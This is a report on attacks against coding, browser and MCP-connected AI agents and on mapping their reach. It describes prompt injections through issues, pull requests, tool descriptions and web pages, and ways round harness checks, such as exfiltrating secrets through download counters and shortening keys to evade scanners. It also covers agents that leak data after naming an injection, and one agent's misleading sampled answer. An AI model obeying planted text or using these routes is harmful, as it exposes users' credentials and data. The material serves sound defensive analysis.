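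Cornelißen considers only the first step of AgentCorruption new, because a sentence in a chat was enough to carry it out. Attackers have long made web applications fetch credentials from metadata services, but they usually needed a programming mistake that let an outsider choose the address. An agent's web tool is meant to fetch addresses that come up in conversation, so there is no such mistake to correct, and the platform has to block sensitive addresses such as the metadata service's.

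If an attacker alters an agent's long-term memory, the agent may treat the altered memory as an instruction in every later conversation. False records in a database normally can't control a program unless something else also goes wrong. Replacing the stolen credentials does not remove the altered memory, so the shop would have to inspect the agent's memory as well.

Google's and Vercel's advisories classify the CoreBreak flaws in their products as incorrect authorisation, a category that predates agents. The error now occurs in a new place, the agent's conversation history, which is both a record of what was said and the source of the harness's next command. Anyone who can write to the history may therefore be able to issue commands, unless the harness verifies who wrote each part. The fixes tie a tool call or an approval more closely to something the model produced. They don't help when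 planted text has led the model to produce the call, since a change to the shop's payment address would then come from a genuine model turn and pass the check.

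## Agents in developer tools and browsers

An engineer has to create a role for the shop's operational agent before it can restart anything. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually needs no such step, because it can use whatever files, keys and logins the developer already has. A browser agent can likewise use any site where its user is signed in, including a cloud provider's administration console. An organisation may therefore have agents with administrative access that nobody decided to give them.

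### What a coding agent inherits

A program normally receives a copy of the environment variables of the program that started it. Developers often keep cloud keys and access tokens in these named values, so any shell command that a coding agent runs can read them. Goel calls this "ambient authority leakage". In Goel's experiment, the agent accessed secrets in its environment in all ten runs without safeguards.

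*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies and defines six levels of autonomy for coding tools, from 0 to 5. The danger grows most at levels 3 and 4. At level 3, the agent starts to run commands and install packages, so a mistake can affect the developer's machine or a build server. At level 4, people check only the finished result, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone sees it. The same product can be at either level, depending on how a team uses it.

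Many teams also run coding agents in build pipelines, the automated systems that test, package and release software. On GitHub, a site that hosts source code, a new issue (a bug report or request) or pull request (a proposed change to the code) can start a workflow on a temporary machine called a runner. According to Microsoft (2026), the runner may hold a GitHub token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for other services. Strangers can usually open issues in a public repository, so an agent that reads issues on the runner may process a stranger's text on the same machine that holds the project's credentials.

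Microsoft found injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. Some of the attempts were hidden in comments that GitHub doesn't display but a model still reads. Someone submitted a malicious request, disguised as a "diagnostic telemetry" feature, to a copy of a large documentation project. The agent drafted a change containing invisible code that would have stolen the session tokens of visitors to the documentation site. Microsoft thinks the person was using the copy to test the attack.

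### Novee's attacks on three coding agents

Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds AI agents for penetration testing, attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories. He used the vendors' default configurations, so they could not blame customer misconfiguration. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single untrusted GitHub issue was enough to start an attack.

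Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes a similar sequence that begins with a pull request whose description looks like a tidy bug report and includes shell commands. The agent extracts the commands, the harness approves them because they look safe, and the workflow posts their output on the public thread. It is reasonable to approve a command that only reads and to post an agent's findings where the maintainers can see them, but together these decisions publish any secret the command reads. Meged calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and says the vulnerabilities lie in how the harness makes and combines these decisions.

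Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged found three successive flaws in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in GitHub workflows. The harness put each command through 23 security checks. One check treated an option of git, the version-control program, as harmless text, but git read it as the path of a program to run. This let Meged run any code he liked. After Anthropic removed the agent's shell access, Meged extracted secrets using read commands that the harness approved automatically.

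The third flaw was in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. The tool could fetch any address on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, without asking the user. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads and displays the totals. An attacker could publish a set of files and plant instructions for the agent to fetch some of them, so that the changes in the totals encoded a secret. The attacker could then read the secret from Hugging Face without the agent ever contacting a server that the attacker owned.

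Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw 6.0 out of 10 (medium). The security company Wiz also lists a score of 9.1 (critical) under an older version of the same rating system. A team that prioritizes patches by severity could fix this flaw early or late depending on which score it uses.

A flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, received the maximum severity rating of 10.0. Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), gives two causes. When the program ran without a person present, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it, even if the folder contained a stranger's pull request. In a mode that approves all tool calls, it also ignored the owner's detailed list of permitted shell commands, so it could run any command even if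 the owner had allowed only one harmless one.

Google had also tried to remove secrets from the environment of the commands the agent ran, but according to Witts, a command could still read them from the parent process that had started it. Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, reports that an attacker could have used a stolen GitHub token to alter Gemini CLI's main repository, and that the altered code could then have spread to organisations that use the program.

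The problem in OpenAI's Codex involved two runs of the agent that shared a folder. Coding agents read standing instructions from a file called AGENTS.md. An attacker could get the first run to write new instructions into this file, and the second run, which had more privileges, would then load them as trusted. Neither Underhill nor Witts gives a severity rating for this problem.

### How the vendors responded

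All three vendors fixed the flaws before Meged presented the full attacks in August 2026. OpenAI split its workflow into isolated jobs and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Underhill reports that other organisations that use one workspace for several runs may still be vulnerable, because OpenAI made the change in its own repository.

Google now requires an explicit decision to trust a folder when no person is present, and it enforces the list of permitted commands even in the mode that approves everything. These changes broke some existing workflows. Workflow owners must still decide whether a workflow's inputs are trustworthy and harden the workflow if they are not.

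Anthropic paid Meged for each round of findings. He told Help Net Security that Anthropic's fixes were not lazy, but that he learned from each patch where to look next. He argues that paying for one bypass at a time encourages a vendor to consider a problem closed when the underlying weakness remains. He wants the harness to recheck trust when it uses something, rather than rely on an earlier label such as "read-only" or "pre-approved". Novee sells this kind of testing, so it benefits if the problem looks widespread, but Google and Anthropic confirmed the main flaws in their own advisories.

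Microsoft independently found another gap in Claude Code Action. Anthropic had put shell commands in a sandbox that did not contain the workflow's secrets, but the file-reading tool ran outside it. Microsoft planted a request for a "compliance review" that got the model to shorten the key it found, so that GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets no longer recognised it. Microsoft reported the gap on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files on 5 May.

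Microsoft recommends that a workflow never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or communicate with the outside. This rule would have stopped most of these attacks. Under it, an agent that sorts the shop's bug reports could read issues and add labels, provided that its runner held no secrets. The rule is difficult to apply because reviewers must recognise every means of outside communication, and few would have thought of a public file's download counter.

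### The unauthorised Cline release

*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a real attack involving Cline, which makes a coding agent. In December 2025, Cline added a workflow to sort incoming GitHub issues. The workflow ran Claude Code Action with shell access, and anyone on GitHub could trigger it.

The workflow could not change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache (a store of files that later jobs reuse) with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases and held the publishing credentials. An attacker who got the agent to run code could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the legitimate files, then leave altered ones for the release workflow to load.

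Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported this on 1 January 2026 and got no response. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within half an hour. But while replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong publishing token for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, so the exposed token still worked. On 17 February someone used it to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the autonomous agent covered by MITRE's investigation. That version remained available for about eight hours.

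The damage was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline found no stolen user data. An intruder with worse intentions could have put malicious code in that release. Rizwan writes that giving a model shell access while it reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline now publishes without long-lived npm tokens.

### Amazon Kiro

On a developer's machine, the planted text can come from a downloaded project. The security company Mindgard found that a malicious project could make Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent, send out sensitive local information. According to The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026), the developer had to open the project through its workspace file and then send the agent a message of any kind.

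The agent treated text in the project as instructions, read the sensitive information and wrote it into the editor's settings. Kiro Powers, a feature that adds tools and guidance to the agent, then used the altered settings to make a network request that sent the information to the attacker. Marking the project as untrusted did not prevent the leak. An editor's agent has good reasons to read files and edit settings, and the network request came from a different feature, so a check on any one step could easily have missed the leak.

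Mindgard reported the Kiro flaw to Amazon on 11 December 2025, according to its *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection*. Amazon fixed the flaw in an update on 15 January, and The Hacker News published the details in August. Mindgard demonstrated the attack on one Windows version of Kiro that is now long out of date.

A later flaw in Kiro let an attacker run commands. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) explains that Kiro's agent could write to files whose contents the editor runs automatically when a developer opens a folder. One such file lists the MCP servers that Kiro starts, and hidden text on a web page could make the agent rewrite it. In the web page attack that Intezer (2026) describes, the developer had asked Kiro only for a legitimate action and never saw a suspicious request for approval. Version 0.11 fixed the flaw.

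### Third-party MCP servers and their descriptions

When an MCP server is added to an agent, the harness gives the model the server's description of each tool so that the model knows when to use it. Whoever runs the server writes these descriptions, so an attacker who can add a server can also put text in the model's context. *MCP-ITP* (2026) defines tool poisoning as putting malicious instructions in a tool's description. These instructions enter the context when the harness registers the tool, before the agent has called anything.

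Suppose a developer at the shop connects a third-party server that looks up exchange rates. Its description could contain an instruction to include the contents of a settings file with every request, supposedly for accuracy. It could also contain instructions meant to change how the agent uses its other tools. *MCP-38* (2026) notes that a person reviewing the tool may not see such instructions, for example because the attacker uses characters that take up no space on the screen.

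Some misleading tool descriptions contain no obvious instruction. *MCP-DPT* (2026) lists descriptions that call a tool the "most accurate" so that the agent prefers it to a safer one. It also lists malicious automatic updates and servers that imitate the name of a trusted tool. Updates are a particular problem for a company that reviews a server only once, because they can change the server after the review.

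Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested these attacks in twelve frameworks for building agents. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests overall, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. They defined success broadly. In about two thirds of the successful attacks, the evidence was that the agent had issued the attacker's tool call. They verified that a secret had leaked in 12.1% of the successes, or just under 3% of all tests.

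The choice of model matters more than the choice of framework, because an audit of the code found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of the twelve frameworks. Again, recognising an attack did not guarantee safety. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes described the text as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway.

### From a developer's machine to the cloud

Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes an attack on Amazon Q, another of Amazon's coding assistants, that didn't require misleading the model. An MCP configuration names the command that starts each server. Amazon Q's extension for the editor VS Code read such a configuration from the project folder and ran the command without asking the developer, and the command inherited the developer's environment variables.

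Wiz showed that a planted configuration could use the developer's active AWS session. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says that the developer first had to accept a prompt to trust the project, but Wiz found no such check. Developers routinely accept these prompts to start work, so the disagreement may matter little in practice. Amazon deployed a fix in May 2026, and Amazon Q now asks before it starts a server from a project's files. Researchers have reported related flaws in Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf.

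The attacker's gains depend on the developer's access. According to Wiz, an attacker could create cloud users and access keys that keep working after the original session ends, and could reach internal services through the laptop's connection to the company's private network. Access to a build pipeline can be even more useful. If the shop's pipeline releases the checkout service, an attacker with the pipeline's credentials could publish an altered version that copies customers' card details. That version would run in the shop's cluster with checkout's normal permissions, without involving the operational agent.

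### Why website isolation does not contain an agent

Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to stop one website from interfering with another. Under this policy, a script from one origin generally cannot read pages from a different origin. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port, so the shop's site and its cloud provider's console have different origins. If an engineer has both open, a malicious script on the shop's site cannot read the console, even though the engineer is signed in there.

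The same-origin policy restricts scripts but, by design, leaves users free to read a number on one site and type it into another. A browser agent acts in the user's place. It reads a page, adds the content to the model's context and then clicks or types on any other page it can open. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) cites several studies observing that such an agent carries data and actions across the origins that a browser keeps apart. For example, text on a supplier's site could lead an engineer's agent to open the cloud console and create a new administrator.

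Websites' own protections don't help much either. In cross-site request forgery, an old attack, a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is signed in. Sites commonly prevent this by putting a secret value in their own forms that the malicious page cannot read, and rejecting requests without it. But the agent opens the genuine form and submits it as a user would, so its request includes the secret value.

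### Attacks on browser agents

One of the best-known demonstrations involved Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Brave, which makes a competing browser, published it in August 2025. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment and then asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a login code, read the code in the user's open Gmail account and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. An attacker could have used them to take over the Perplexity account.

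The user had asked only for a summary, and each site received what looked like a normal visit from a signed-in customer. Brave had reported the flaw in July and said after publication that Perplexity's fix was still incomplete.

In December 2025, OpenAI described an attack it had found while testing the agent in its Atlas browser. A malicious email told the agent to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email in the inbox and sent the resignation. OpenAI then retrained the model to resist the attack.

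Later research examines actions that would give an attacker lasting access. *The Agent Clicks Approve* studies text on a page that leads an agent to authorise access the user's task never mentioned. Many services let an outside application request access to an account through a page with an "approve" button. If an agent clicks it, the application can keep using that access after the browser has closed. The paper also cites attacks that present signing in as a necessary step to get the agent to type the user's password into the attacker's page.

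*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) tests whether planted text can make an agent carry private data from one site to another. A second model writes the attacks and revises them after each failure. If the agent notices and refuses an attempt, this model makes the wording less openly malicious.

### What browser makers have done

When Anthropic began testing its Claude extension for the Chrome browser in August 2025, it reported results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without added protections, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. New safeguards, including permissions for each site and confirmation before risky actions, reduced this to 11.2%. On a smaller set of attacks specific to browsers, such as hidden form fields, the safeguards reduced the rate from 35.7% to zero.

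In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an automated attacker combining several techniques succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards. Anthropic chose both sets of tests, and because they differ, the drop from 11.2% to 1% is not a clean measure of progress. It wrote that 1% was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. All of these models are now old, and the low rate that Shaikh and Montaruli found for Claude Fable 5 suggests that resistance has improved, although they tested tool descriptions, not web pages.

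OpenAI trains an automated attacker to find injections that work on Atlas, then trains the agent to resist them. In December 2025 the company said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people. It advised users to keep the agent signed out of their accounts unless a task requires them, and to give it specific instructions. For an administrator, keeping the agent signed out is probably the most effective of these measures, because an agent that isn't signed in to the console can do little there.

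Google's design for Chrome, also announced in December 2025, addresses the missing separation between sites more directly. For each task, Chrome limits which sites the agent may read and which it may also act on. A second model checks whether a proposed action fits the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. Chrome also asks the user before making purchases or taking some other sensitive steps.

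Such limits should stop an agent summarising a supplier's site from opening the cloud console. They are less useful when the task needs both sites, for example when an engineer asks the agent to follow the payment provider's published instructions and update the shop's settings in the console. Altered instructions could then supply a false payment address, just as a planted log entry could.

### Permissions for part of a page

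Limiting an agent by site is also coarse. A browser agent checking one calendar entry can see everything else on the page (Sharma and Grossman, 2026). *AC4A* proposes permissions that combine an action, such as reading or writing, with a part of the application. A user could let an agent read the events for 15 October 2026 but not the rest of the year.

When the agent tries to do something, the system works out what permission the action needs and subtracts each permission the user has granted:

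$$\text{difference}(\text{Need}, \text{Have}) \rightarrow \text{Remaining}$$

The system allows an action only if the agent's permissions cover everything the action needs. If the agent needs to read events for October and November but has permission only for October, the system refuses. The check does not involve the model, so planted text cannot change the result.

A cloud console with such permissions could let an agent read a service's error rate without letting it create users. But the application's developer has to state which permission each part of a page requires, and large consoles have many parts. Sharma and Grossman also acknowledge that access control cannot ensure that an agent takes the right action, only a permitted one. Such permissions would not stop the agent that copies customers' details into a contractor's ticket. *SPIDES* (2026) instead applies information-flow control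 to browser agents, restricting where data may go after the agent has read it.

### What a signed-in session is worth

If an attacker redirects a browser agent while an administrator is signed in to a cloud console, the attacker can attempt anything the administrator can do there, such as opening storage to the internet, changing a firewall rule or creating an access key for later use. The administrator has already passed the kind of sign-in checks that delayed the Storm-0501 group, though a console may require a second factor again before the most sensitive changes.

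The same applies to the other systems that a company runs through a browser. In a ticketing system, the agent could read past incidents and the credentials that staff have pasted into them. In an identity system, it could reset a colleague's password or approve an application's access to all company email. The requests would come from the administrator's computer and session, so the service's records would normally show the administrator's name.

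## Mapping what an agent can reach across environments

An agent's permissions in one system don't reliably show what it can do through other systems. SpecterOps' *Protecting GitHub Environments with BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) describes a breach, documented by the security firm Mandiant, that began with a malicious package on a developer's machine. The attackers stole a GitHub token from the machine. GitHub's workflows could act as an administrator in the company's AWS account, so the attackers got into AWS without opening its console. Within 72 hours they had copied production data and destroyed infrastructure.

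SpecterOps, which sells BloodHound, a tool for mapping such paths, found a similar weakness at a client. Any employee with an account in the client's sign-in system could take over important repositories and, through them, powerful AWS roles. A review of any one platform's settings would not have revealed this, because the path crossed several.

### Nodes and edges

An access map is a graph that joins these platforms. Its nodes are people, agents, credentials, tools, data and systems. Each edge points from one node to another and means "can read", "can change", "can assume the identity of" or "triggers". These edges separate reading from changing, unlike the permission pairs of Siu and colleagues. This takes more work, but the distinction matters because an agent that can only read a file cannot use it to pass text to the next agent that opens it.

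Most cloud edges come from permission records, and working out a single edge often takes several of them. AWS, for example, combines policies on identities, resources and whole organisations with trust policies, which specify who may assume a role. *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) describes a build account in a development environment that cannot administer production but can change a function that runs under a stronger role. That role can assume a deployment role that leads to production, even though no policy in the chain gives development access to production.

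Repository settings determine the edges that show who can change code, who can skip review and which workflows a change triggers. Together with the cloud's trust policies, they also determine the edge that the attackers used in the Mandiant case. SpecterOps calls this edge *GH_CanAssumeIdentity* and draws it from a repository, branch or deployment environment to a cloud identity. A workflow that runs from that repository, branch or environment can get a signed token from GitHub that the cloud provider accepts, so anyone who can run such a workflow can act as the cloud identity.

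Some edges exist only under certain conditions. In SpecterOps' *GH_CanPwnRequest*, a person who can read and copy a repository can get code into its pipeline only if the repository has a workflow with a particular weakness. They can then reach a cloud role only if the workflow also has permission to request identity tokens. A map that omits such conditions will contain many paths that nobody could follow.

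MCP configuration files show which tools an agent on a laptop can use. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and similar programs keep these files in the user's profile, so the files are evidence of an agent even when it is not running (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*). Many programs also read a second file inside each project. Canale and Soulis's detector doesn't read the project files, so it misses any MCP server that a developer has added for one project.

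Approved app connections are another source. SpecterOps uses a graph edge to show which access tokens and installed apps can reach a GitHub repository. Agent identities in Microsoft's identity system extend the existing application records, according to Datadog Security Labs, so an organization can look for agents among its registered apps. It must also check whose permissions each agent uses. In Kohler's example, a junior employee can run an agent that reaches sensitive Azure resources with its builder's credentials.

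Browser sessions are probably the hardest edges to record. A sign-in log records an administrator's session in the cloud console, but not whether an agent in the same browser can use it. An organization can approximate these edges by listing which administrators have a browser agent installed and assuming that each agent can use every site its administrator is signed in to.

### Missing connections and unregistered agents

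Tools that never call each other can still exchange data through shared storage, and permission records rarely show this. *ACaM* (2026), a method for analysing an agent's source code, gives each storage channel its own node and records which parts of the program read from or write to it. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling the changes agents make, lists other routes an owner has to inventory: direct APIs, shell credentials, remote sessions, sub-agents, administrative clients and inherited tokens. Its bypass experiment covered three routes, and the design assumes that someone has found the rest.

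A sub-agent may inherit its parent's access. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) simulated 2,000 cases of delegation in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 if it had received its parent's token unchanged, compared with an average of 1.5 if it had received authority only for its own task.

A map can also miss whole agents. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* cites a survey behind an industry briefing, in which only 21% of executives reported complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use or data access. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server. The vendor estimates that security teams know of about a third of the AI in their organisations. It sells discovery tools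 and based the estimate on its own customers, so the share could be quite different elsewhere.

Unregistered agents are difficult to detect by behaviour because ordinary programs, such as package installers, also contact remote services and run commands. Canale and Soulis tested this with "behavioural twins", which are copies of an agent that contact an ordinary service instead of a language model. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. Their detector, which also uses the remote service's identity and the configuration files, flagged none of the twins and found each of 12 synthetic agents in most of five runs.

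That was a small test on one Windows workstation. The detector found an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three, and it missed very short-lived agents and those inside a Linux environment on the same machine.

An agent can also create scripts and further agents that nobody has registered. In a simple model of this by Canale and Soulis, the number of unapproved tools grows exponentially when

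$$\sigma\varphi > \delta$$

Here $\varphi$ is the share of unapproved tools that can create others without a person, $\sigma$ is the number each of those creates per month, and $\delta$ is the share of all unapproved tools that the company removes or people abandon each month. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of $\sigma$, so the model is useful for explaining why removal has to keep pace with creation, but not for forecasting how many agents a company will have.

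*Agentic AI's Shadow Pipeline*, from the security company TrendAI, advises companies to inventory external content sources along with agents, service accounts and MCP servers. These sources are easy to forget because they hold no permissions, but the search for dangerous paths starts from them.

### Computing reach

An agent's reach is every node it can get to by following the map's edges. The search lists the nodes the agent can control or influence separately from those it can only read.

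1. Put the starting node on the control list.
2. From each node on the control list, follow every "can change", "can assume the identity of" and "triggers" edge, and add the node at the other end to the control list.
3. Follow every "can read" edge and add the node at the other end to the read list. If that node is a usable credential, such as a key, add it to the control list instead.
4. For each piece of data on the control list, add every agent that can read it to the control list, because text placed there may redirect that agent.
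5. If an edge has a condition, such as an approval, follow it only when something on the control list can meet the condition.
6. Repeat from step 2 until neither list grows.

If $C(a)$ is the final control list for a starting node $a$ and $R(a)$ is the read list, then

$$\text{Reach}(a) = \big(C(a) \cup R(a)\big) \setminus \{a\}$$

where the last part removes the starting node from its own reach. Step 4 is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that planted text works every time and gives the attacker all of the second agent's authority.

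A dangerous path starts with text that an outsider can write, passes through an agent, and ends at a sensitive system or an outward channel, such as a public comment or an email. To find these paths, the shop runs the search from each place where outsiders can write and records which node led to each new one. An outward channel is mainly a concern if an agent on the path can also read something private.

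Researchers have built similar searches that cover one agent program at a time. *AgentFlow* (2026) reports a risk when text from a prompt can reach an agent, the agent can run a sensitive tool, and the text can influence the values passed to that tool. *AgentLens* (2026) treats an agent's guardrails as conditions along a path and uses the paths it finds to design attacks that test whether those paths work in practice.

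### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent at the shop sorts public bug reports, edits the source code and opens pull requests to merge its edits. A build pipeline tests every edit, but it can use its deployment role only after someone approves the pull request. An administrator has a browser agent and is signed in to both the code-hosting site and the cloud console. The map has twelve nodes.

| From | Edge | To |
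|---|---|---|
| Stranger | can change | Bug reports |
| Coding agent | can read and change | Bug reports |
| Coding agent | can read and change | Source code |
| Coding agent | can read and change | Change requests |
| Source code | triggers | Build pipeline |
| Build pipeline | can assume the identity of, after approval | Deployment role |
| Deployment role | can change | Shop's cluster |
| Shop's cluster | can read | Customer records |
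| Administrator | can assume the identity of | Browser session |
| Browser agent | can assume the identity of | Browser session |
| Browser agent | can read | Change requests |
| Browser session | can change (by approving) | Change requests |
| Browser session | can change | Shop's cluster |

The coding agent has direct permissions on three nodes: the bug reports, the source code and the change requests. Someone reviewing its account would find nothing connected to the running shop.

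The coding agent can reach nine nodes. Editing the source code triggers the pipeline. The browser agent reads the change requests, so text in one of them could lead it to approve the change using the administrator's session. The pipeline can then assume the deployment role and alter the cluster, which can read the customer records. Only the two people are outside the coding agent's reach. The stranger has permission on one node, the bug reports, but can reach ten, which are the coding agent and the nine nodes it can reach.

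Requiring the administrator to approve changes in person with a physical security key removes the edge by which the browser session approves change requests. This reduces the coding agent's reach only from nine to eight. The coding agent can no longer reach the deployment role, though it can still reach the cluster because the browser agent can change the cluster directly in the cloud console.

If the shop instead leaves approvals as they were and stops the browser agent from reading change requests, the coding agent's reach falls from nine to four: the bug reports, the source code, the change requests and the pipeline. The administrator loses a convenient way to summarise proposed changes. One dangerous path also remains, in which a stranger's bug report could lead the coding agent to post private source code in a public reply.

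The count of four depends on the map being complete. If the browser agent can also open the public bug reports, where the coding agent posts replies, the true reach is still nine. The count also assumes that the pipeline's test runs hold no secrets.

### Least autonomy

Under least privilege, a principle from the 1970s, each user or program gets only the permissions it needs. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that this is not enough when one agent can influence another, because their permissions then combine. Parisel instead proposes least autonomy, which also limits what an agent can do through the agents it influences.

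Parisel represents a company as a tree of divisions, departments and teams, with resources at the ends of the branches. The distance between two actions depends on where their resources sit:

$$d(a,b) = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

$D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. $F$ is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with sensitivity. In Parisel's example, a sensitive finance resource and an engineering resource in the same division are 0.21875 apart, while two resources in different divisions are 0.875 apart.

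One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The model includes an arc between them only if their permissions span at least a threshold distance, $\theta$, that the company sets. For a shared resource, the span is the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. For direct messages, the span is measured across all the actions of both agents.

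An agent's effective autonomy is then its own actions plus those of every agent it can influence through a chain of arcs:

$$\mathcal{E}(U) = \bigcup_{V:\ U \leadsto^{*} V} \mathcal{A}(V)$$

$\mathcal{A}(V)$ is the set of actions assigned to agent $V$, and the symbol under the union means that $V$ is $U$ itself or that a chain of arcs leads from $U$ to $V$.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. First, no agent's effective autonomy may contain two actions farther apart than a set budget. Second, the company must have explicitly allowed every arc. Third, agents must not be able to combine their authority in a forbidden way, for example when one agent influences another that approves its access. Parisel calls this example "decision manipulation". The shop has this problem because the coding agent writes the text that the browser agent reads before approving a change.

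Parisel works through an example of ten hypothetical agents with a budget of 0.5. One exceeds the budget without influencing any other agent, because its two permissions are in different divisions. Two others stay within the budget but fail the third condition, because one can influence the other's decision to release something to it. Both would have passed if each agent had been checked separately.

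The threshold could cause the model to miss the shop's problem. With Parisel's example value, two agents whose permissions all lie within one department can never have an arc between them, because the greatest possible distance within a department is 0.0625. If the source code and the cluster both belong to engineering, the model would drop the link between the coding agent and the browser agent before checking for decision manipulation. A small company would need a much lower threshold. The model also treats reading and deleting the same resource as zero distance apart. Parisel has not tested the theory on a real company's permissions.

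### Permission settings and actual authority

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, tested how well agents' permission settings match what the agents can do. They defined 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the project, and examined 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest group that could bring it about, drawn from the agent, its user and any reviewing model.

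OpenCode's Plan setting stops the main agent from using the normal file-editing tool but leaves it access to the shell, so the agent could achieve the same 537 outcomes alone under Plan as under Build, the ordinary setting. Gemini's Plan setting removes the shell, and the number of achievable outcomes fell from 552 to 76. Like OpenCode's Plan setting, the shop's security key closes one route and leaves another open.

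Codex's Full Access setting raised the number of achievable outcomes only from 597 to 599, but it raised the share that the agent could achieve without a reviewer from 53% to 100%. An access map that records only whether a path exists would show almost no change, so it should also record which edges need approval. Starting more agents does not add an approval step. Codex's sub-agents, for example, inherited the main agent's authority, and each could use it independently.

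Chen and colleagues may have missed some routes, so the agents may be able to do more than the study reports. They also count a reviewer as a separate participant even if it reviews carelessly.

### Asking agents to trace access

*Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could work out who can reach what in a real AWS environment with several accounts, without a map built in advance. Claude Code and Codex received read-only credentials and 28 questions, such as which roles can read the company's storage and how far an attacker could get from its most exposed resource. A product from Sola Security, where the researchers work, answered the same questions using a prebuilt model of the environment.

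Each system's score is the share of the three systems' combined findings that it reported, weighted by importance. Sola's product scored 0.549, Claude Code 0.340 and Codex 0.281. On the four questions about how far a compromise could spread, Sola's product scored 0.600, Claude Code 0.278 and Codex 0.288. Sola's product used a cheaper model than the other two, so a stronger model does not explain its lead.

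The most useful finding is how the agents failed. When asked which roles could read the storage, Claude Code reported that no storage bucket had its own access policy. It had sampled only 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets. Across the full set, 65 buckets had policies granting read access to anyone, although other settings may have blocked some of that access. Claude Code disclosed the sample size, but in a separate field below the answer. An engineer who read only the main answer would conclude that there were no bucket policies to investigate.

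Sola was testing its own product, and language models did the scoring. The results also leave out anything that all three systems missed. The agents had limits on turns or time, and better tools might have helped them, but sampling cannot establish that a path is absent. The shop would do better to use an ordinary program to list every permission and run the search, and an agent to explain the results.

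### Keeping a map current

A map can be out of date within weeks. A map made in July 2026 would lack any edges a customer has since created by switching on directed actions in AWS Ops Agent. Parisel advises repeating the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval rules change. Browser sessions change throughout the day as people sign in and out, so it is safer to record every session an administrator's browser agent could have.

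A path shows that an attack is possible but not how likely it is to succeed. The stranger's path to the shop's cluster requires both the coding agent and the browser agent to follow planted text. If each did so in 10% of attempts, independently of the other, about 1% of attempts would succeed. An attacker can improve the odds by trying repeatedly. The shop has to estimate such rates by testing its own agents.

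Removing an edge from the map has no effect on access until someone removes the permission in the system that grants it. Kohler recommends starting with choke points, the edges that many dangerous paths share. In the shop, the browser agent's access to the administrator's session is a choke point because every path from the stranger to the cluster uses it. The map also needs protection, since it lists the routes an attacker would want to find. SpecterOps now lets approved AI agents query its maps through an MCP server, and the shop's map should include any agent with that access.

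## Agent identity and delegated authority

The shop's browser agent is dangerous because it acts through the administrator's login. The shop could instead give the agent its own service account, or issue it a token that names both the agent and the person it is working for and permits only part of what that person can do. The choice affects how much damage a hijacked agent can do, what the logs record and how easily the shop can revoke the agent's access.

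### Three ways to give an agent authority

Suppose an engineer asks the shop's operational agent to find out why checkout is failing, and planted text in a log redirects the agent. The engineer can administer the whole cluster, edit the source code and read company email.

| | Engineer's login | Agent's service account | Token naming both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hijacked agent could do | Anything the engineer can do, including reading email | Anything in the agent's role, such as changing the payment address | Only what the token permits, such as restarting checkout during the next ten minutes |
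| What the audit log would show | The engineer | The agent, but not who asked it to act | The engineer, with the agent acting on their behalf |
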